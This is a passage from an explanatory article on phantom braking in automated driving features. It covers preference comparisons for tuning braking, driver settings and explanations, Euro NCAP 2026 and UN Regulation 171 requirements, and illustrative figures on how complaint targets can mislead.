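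The lack of an override is even harder to interpret than an override, because drivers override only what they notice and have time to correct. In the simulator experiment by Paula and colleagues, most drivers did not press the accelerator before the car stopped. Software that learned from overrides could count these drivers as satisfied, or even classify those who pressed the brake as wanting more braking. Drivers who have switched the system off produce no overrides.

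Asking people to compare recordings avoids some of this bias, because they can see that the road was clear and have time to think. A common model gives each drive a score s and assumes that the probability of preferring drive A to drive B is 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). If 80% of people prefer A, its score is higher than B's by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Like the gambles that Knox and colleagues describe, comparisons can also be used to measure how bad people find a needless slowdown. Researchers find the length of delay at which people are evenly split between the delay and the slowdown.

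People have to make the comparisons themselves. Ren and colleagues also tried a version that assumed the human's recorded path was better than the car's plan. It succeeded in 76.3% of scenes, compared with 81.4% for their own method on the same scenes. Viewers' judgments have a different weakness, because someone watching a screen doesn't feel the braking or worry about the truck behind.

### Settings and explanations for the driver

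If drivers disagree about needless braking, carmakers could let each driver choose. This works well for cruise control. Several Tesla owners wanted a mode that only holds the set speed, and such a mode puts few other people at risk if automatic emergency braking (AEB) stays on.

A sensitivity setting for emergency braking is harder to justify. A driver who raises the threshold from 0.1% to 1% gets fewer needless stops, but pedestrians, who have no say in the choice, share the extra risk. To earn points under Euro NCAP's July 2026 protocol, a car must switch on AEB and collision warnings at the start of every journey and must not let the driver switch them off with a single push of a button.

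The same protocol allows the car to adjust its sensitivity. If a monitoring system shows that the driver is attentive, the car may warn later, and in some of the less central tests it may omit the response. It must return to normal sensitivity within a second if the monitoring fails. This could help drivers like the CR-V owner who was already braking for traffic when the car stopped abruptly. But a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else, and UN Regulation 171, a set of rules for driver assistance published on EUR-Lex, states that current monitoring can't directly detect this.

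Explanations on the display might help even if the car's behaviour stays the same. Lack of information was the most common criticism in Schwager and colleagues' study. Several participants preferred the learning version's speed but rated the ordinary version higher overall, mainly because they didn't understand what the learning version was doing. They suggested an icon or a short text.

When the car slows for a wrong speed limit, a message such as "slowing to 45, limit from map" would explain why, and a button to reject the limit would give the carmaker a labelled example of the error. An explanation is less useful when the car mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, because the message would repeat the mistake. "Obstacle ahead" might persuade some drivers that they had missed something. The message would also come too late to prevent the fright, and it would not help the driver behind.

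### What Euro NCAP and UN Regulation 171 require

Euro NCAP acknowledges criticism of annoying warnings and intrusive interventions and now also assesses driver assistance in real-world driving to improve consumer acceptance. Autocar's *New NCAP crash tests target "annoying" ADAS, reward buttons* reports that testers will rate crash-prevention systems on "smoothness and intuitiveness".

The detailed criteria are narrower than these descriptions suggest. The European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026) describes on-road checks of whether cars show the correct speed limit, which could reduce one cause of needless slowing. The frontal-collision protocol's clearest requirement on false braking is in the head-on tests. If a car travelling at 40 km/h or more slows by more than 35 km/h before such a crash, the manufacturer must submit a dossier showing that the system has a low false-positive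 rate in real driving. Euro NCAP may check this with "True Negative" scenarios, in which the car should not brake.

This goes further than the American rule, because it covers real roads and applies where strong braking earns points. But the criteria do not define "low", and the extra checks are optional. Frontal-collision tests account for 60 of the 100 points for crash avoidance, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, so carmakers still have a strong incentive to make cars brake for every target. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* explains that the new tests add realistic variation to reward consistent safety benefits. Most of these variations, such as darkness, glare and clutter, test whether the car still responds to a real hazard.

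UN Regulation 171 covers systems that assist with speed and steering together, as Autopilot does. It requires them to remain controllable, taking the driver's reaction time into account, and to aim not to disrupt the flow of traffic. Phantom braking arguably violates both requirements, but neither sets a numerical limit.

The regulation also requires monitoring after sale. Manufacturers must promptly notify the authorities of any "safety-critical occurrence" they learn of, which means a collision that injured someone badly enough to need medical help or that set off air bags or similar devices. A needless stop without a crash does not count. At least once a year, they must also report:

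- known safety-critical occurrences
- the number of equipped vehicles and the distance driven with the system active and on standby
- how often the system responded to an unavailable driver
- how often it switched itself off, and why
- the share of distance driven with a set speed above the limit the system had detected

The amended version in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) adds items such as repeated warnings to inattentive drivers and manoeuvres the system abandoned. Neither list includes needless braking or drivers' overrides, though an authority and a manufacturer can agree on additional information. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records that a UN working party adopted further draft amendments in January 2026 and sent them to a vote in June. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting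 group replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety deficiencies.

Manufacturers could, for example, report how often drivers press the accelerator while the system is slowing the car with no vehicle ahead. A computer could count these events without anyone judging whether the braking was needless. Authorities already receive the distance driven with the system active, so they could convert the count into a rate. The count would miss drivers who froze and include some who were just impatient, but it would let regulators compare software versions.

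### How to halve complaints without fixing the car

A carmaker or regulator might be tempted to set a simpler target, such as halving the number of complaints. Suppose a fleet meets 100 real hazards a year. These invented figures show four ways to reach the target:

| What changed | Needless stops | Share that drivers report | Complaints | Hazards without automatic braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
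| Nothing yet | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 20 |
| Better detection | 5,000 | 5% | 250 | 20 |
| Higher braking threshold | 5,000 | 5% | 250 | 35 |
| Half of drivers switch the system off | 5,000 | 5% | 250 | 60 |
| Dealers tell owners the braking is normal | 10,000 | 2.5% | 250 | 20 |

Only better detection gives drivers what they wanted without making the car less safe. Raising the braking threshold reduces complaints but makes the car miss more hazards, and reassuring owners doesn't change how the car brakes. Safety suffers most when drivers stop using the system, yet the complaint count looks the same as in the other cases. A company can end up with a worse outcome without anyone acting dishonestly, because a manager under pressure to reduce complaints will find it cheaper to raise a threshold or rewrite a dealer's script than to improve a camera.

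A better target would cover both unnecessary braking and missed hazards, measured per kilometre driven, with independent reviewers checking a random sample of recordings. The reviewers would have to sample moments when the driver braked hard and the car did nothing, as well as moments when the car braked, because recordings of the car braking would not show the hazards it missed.
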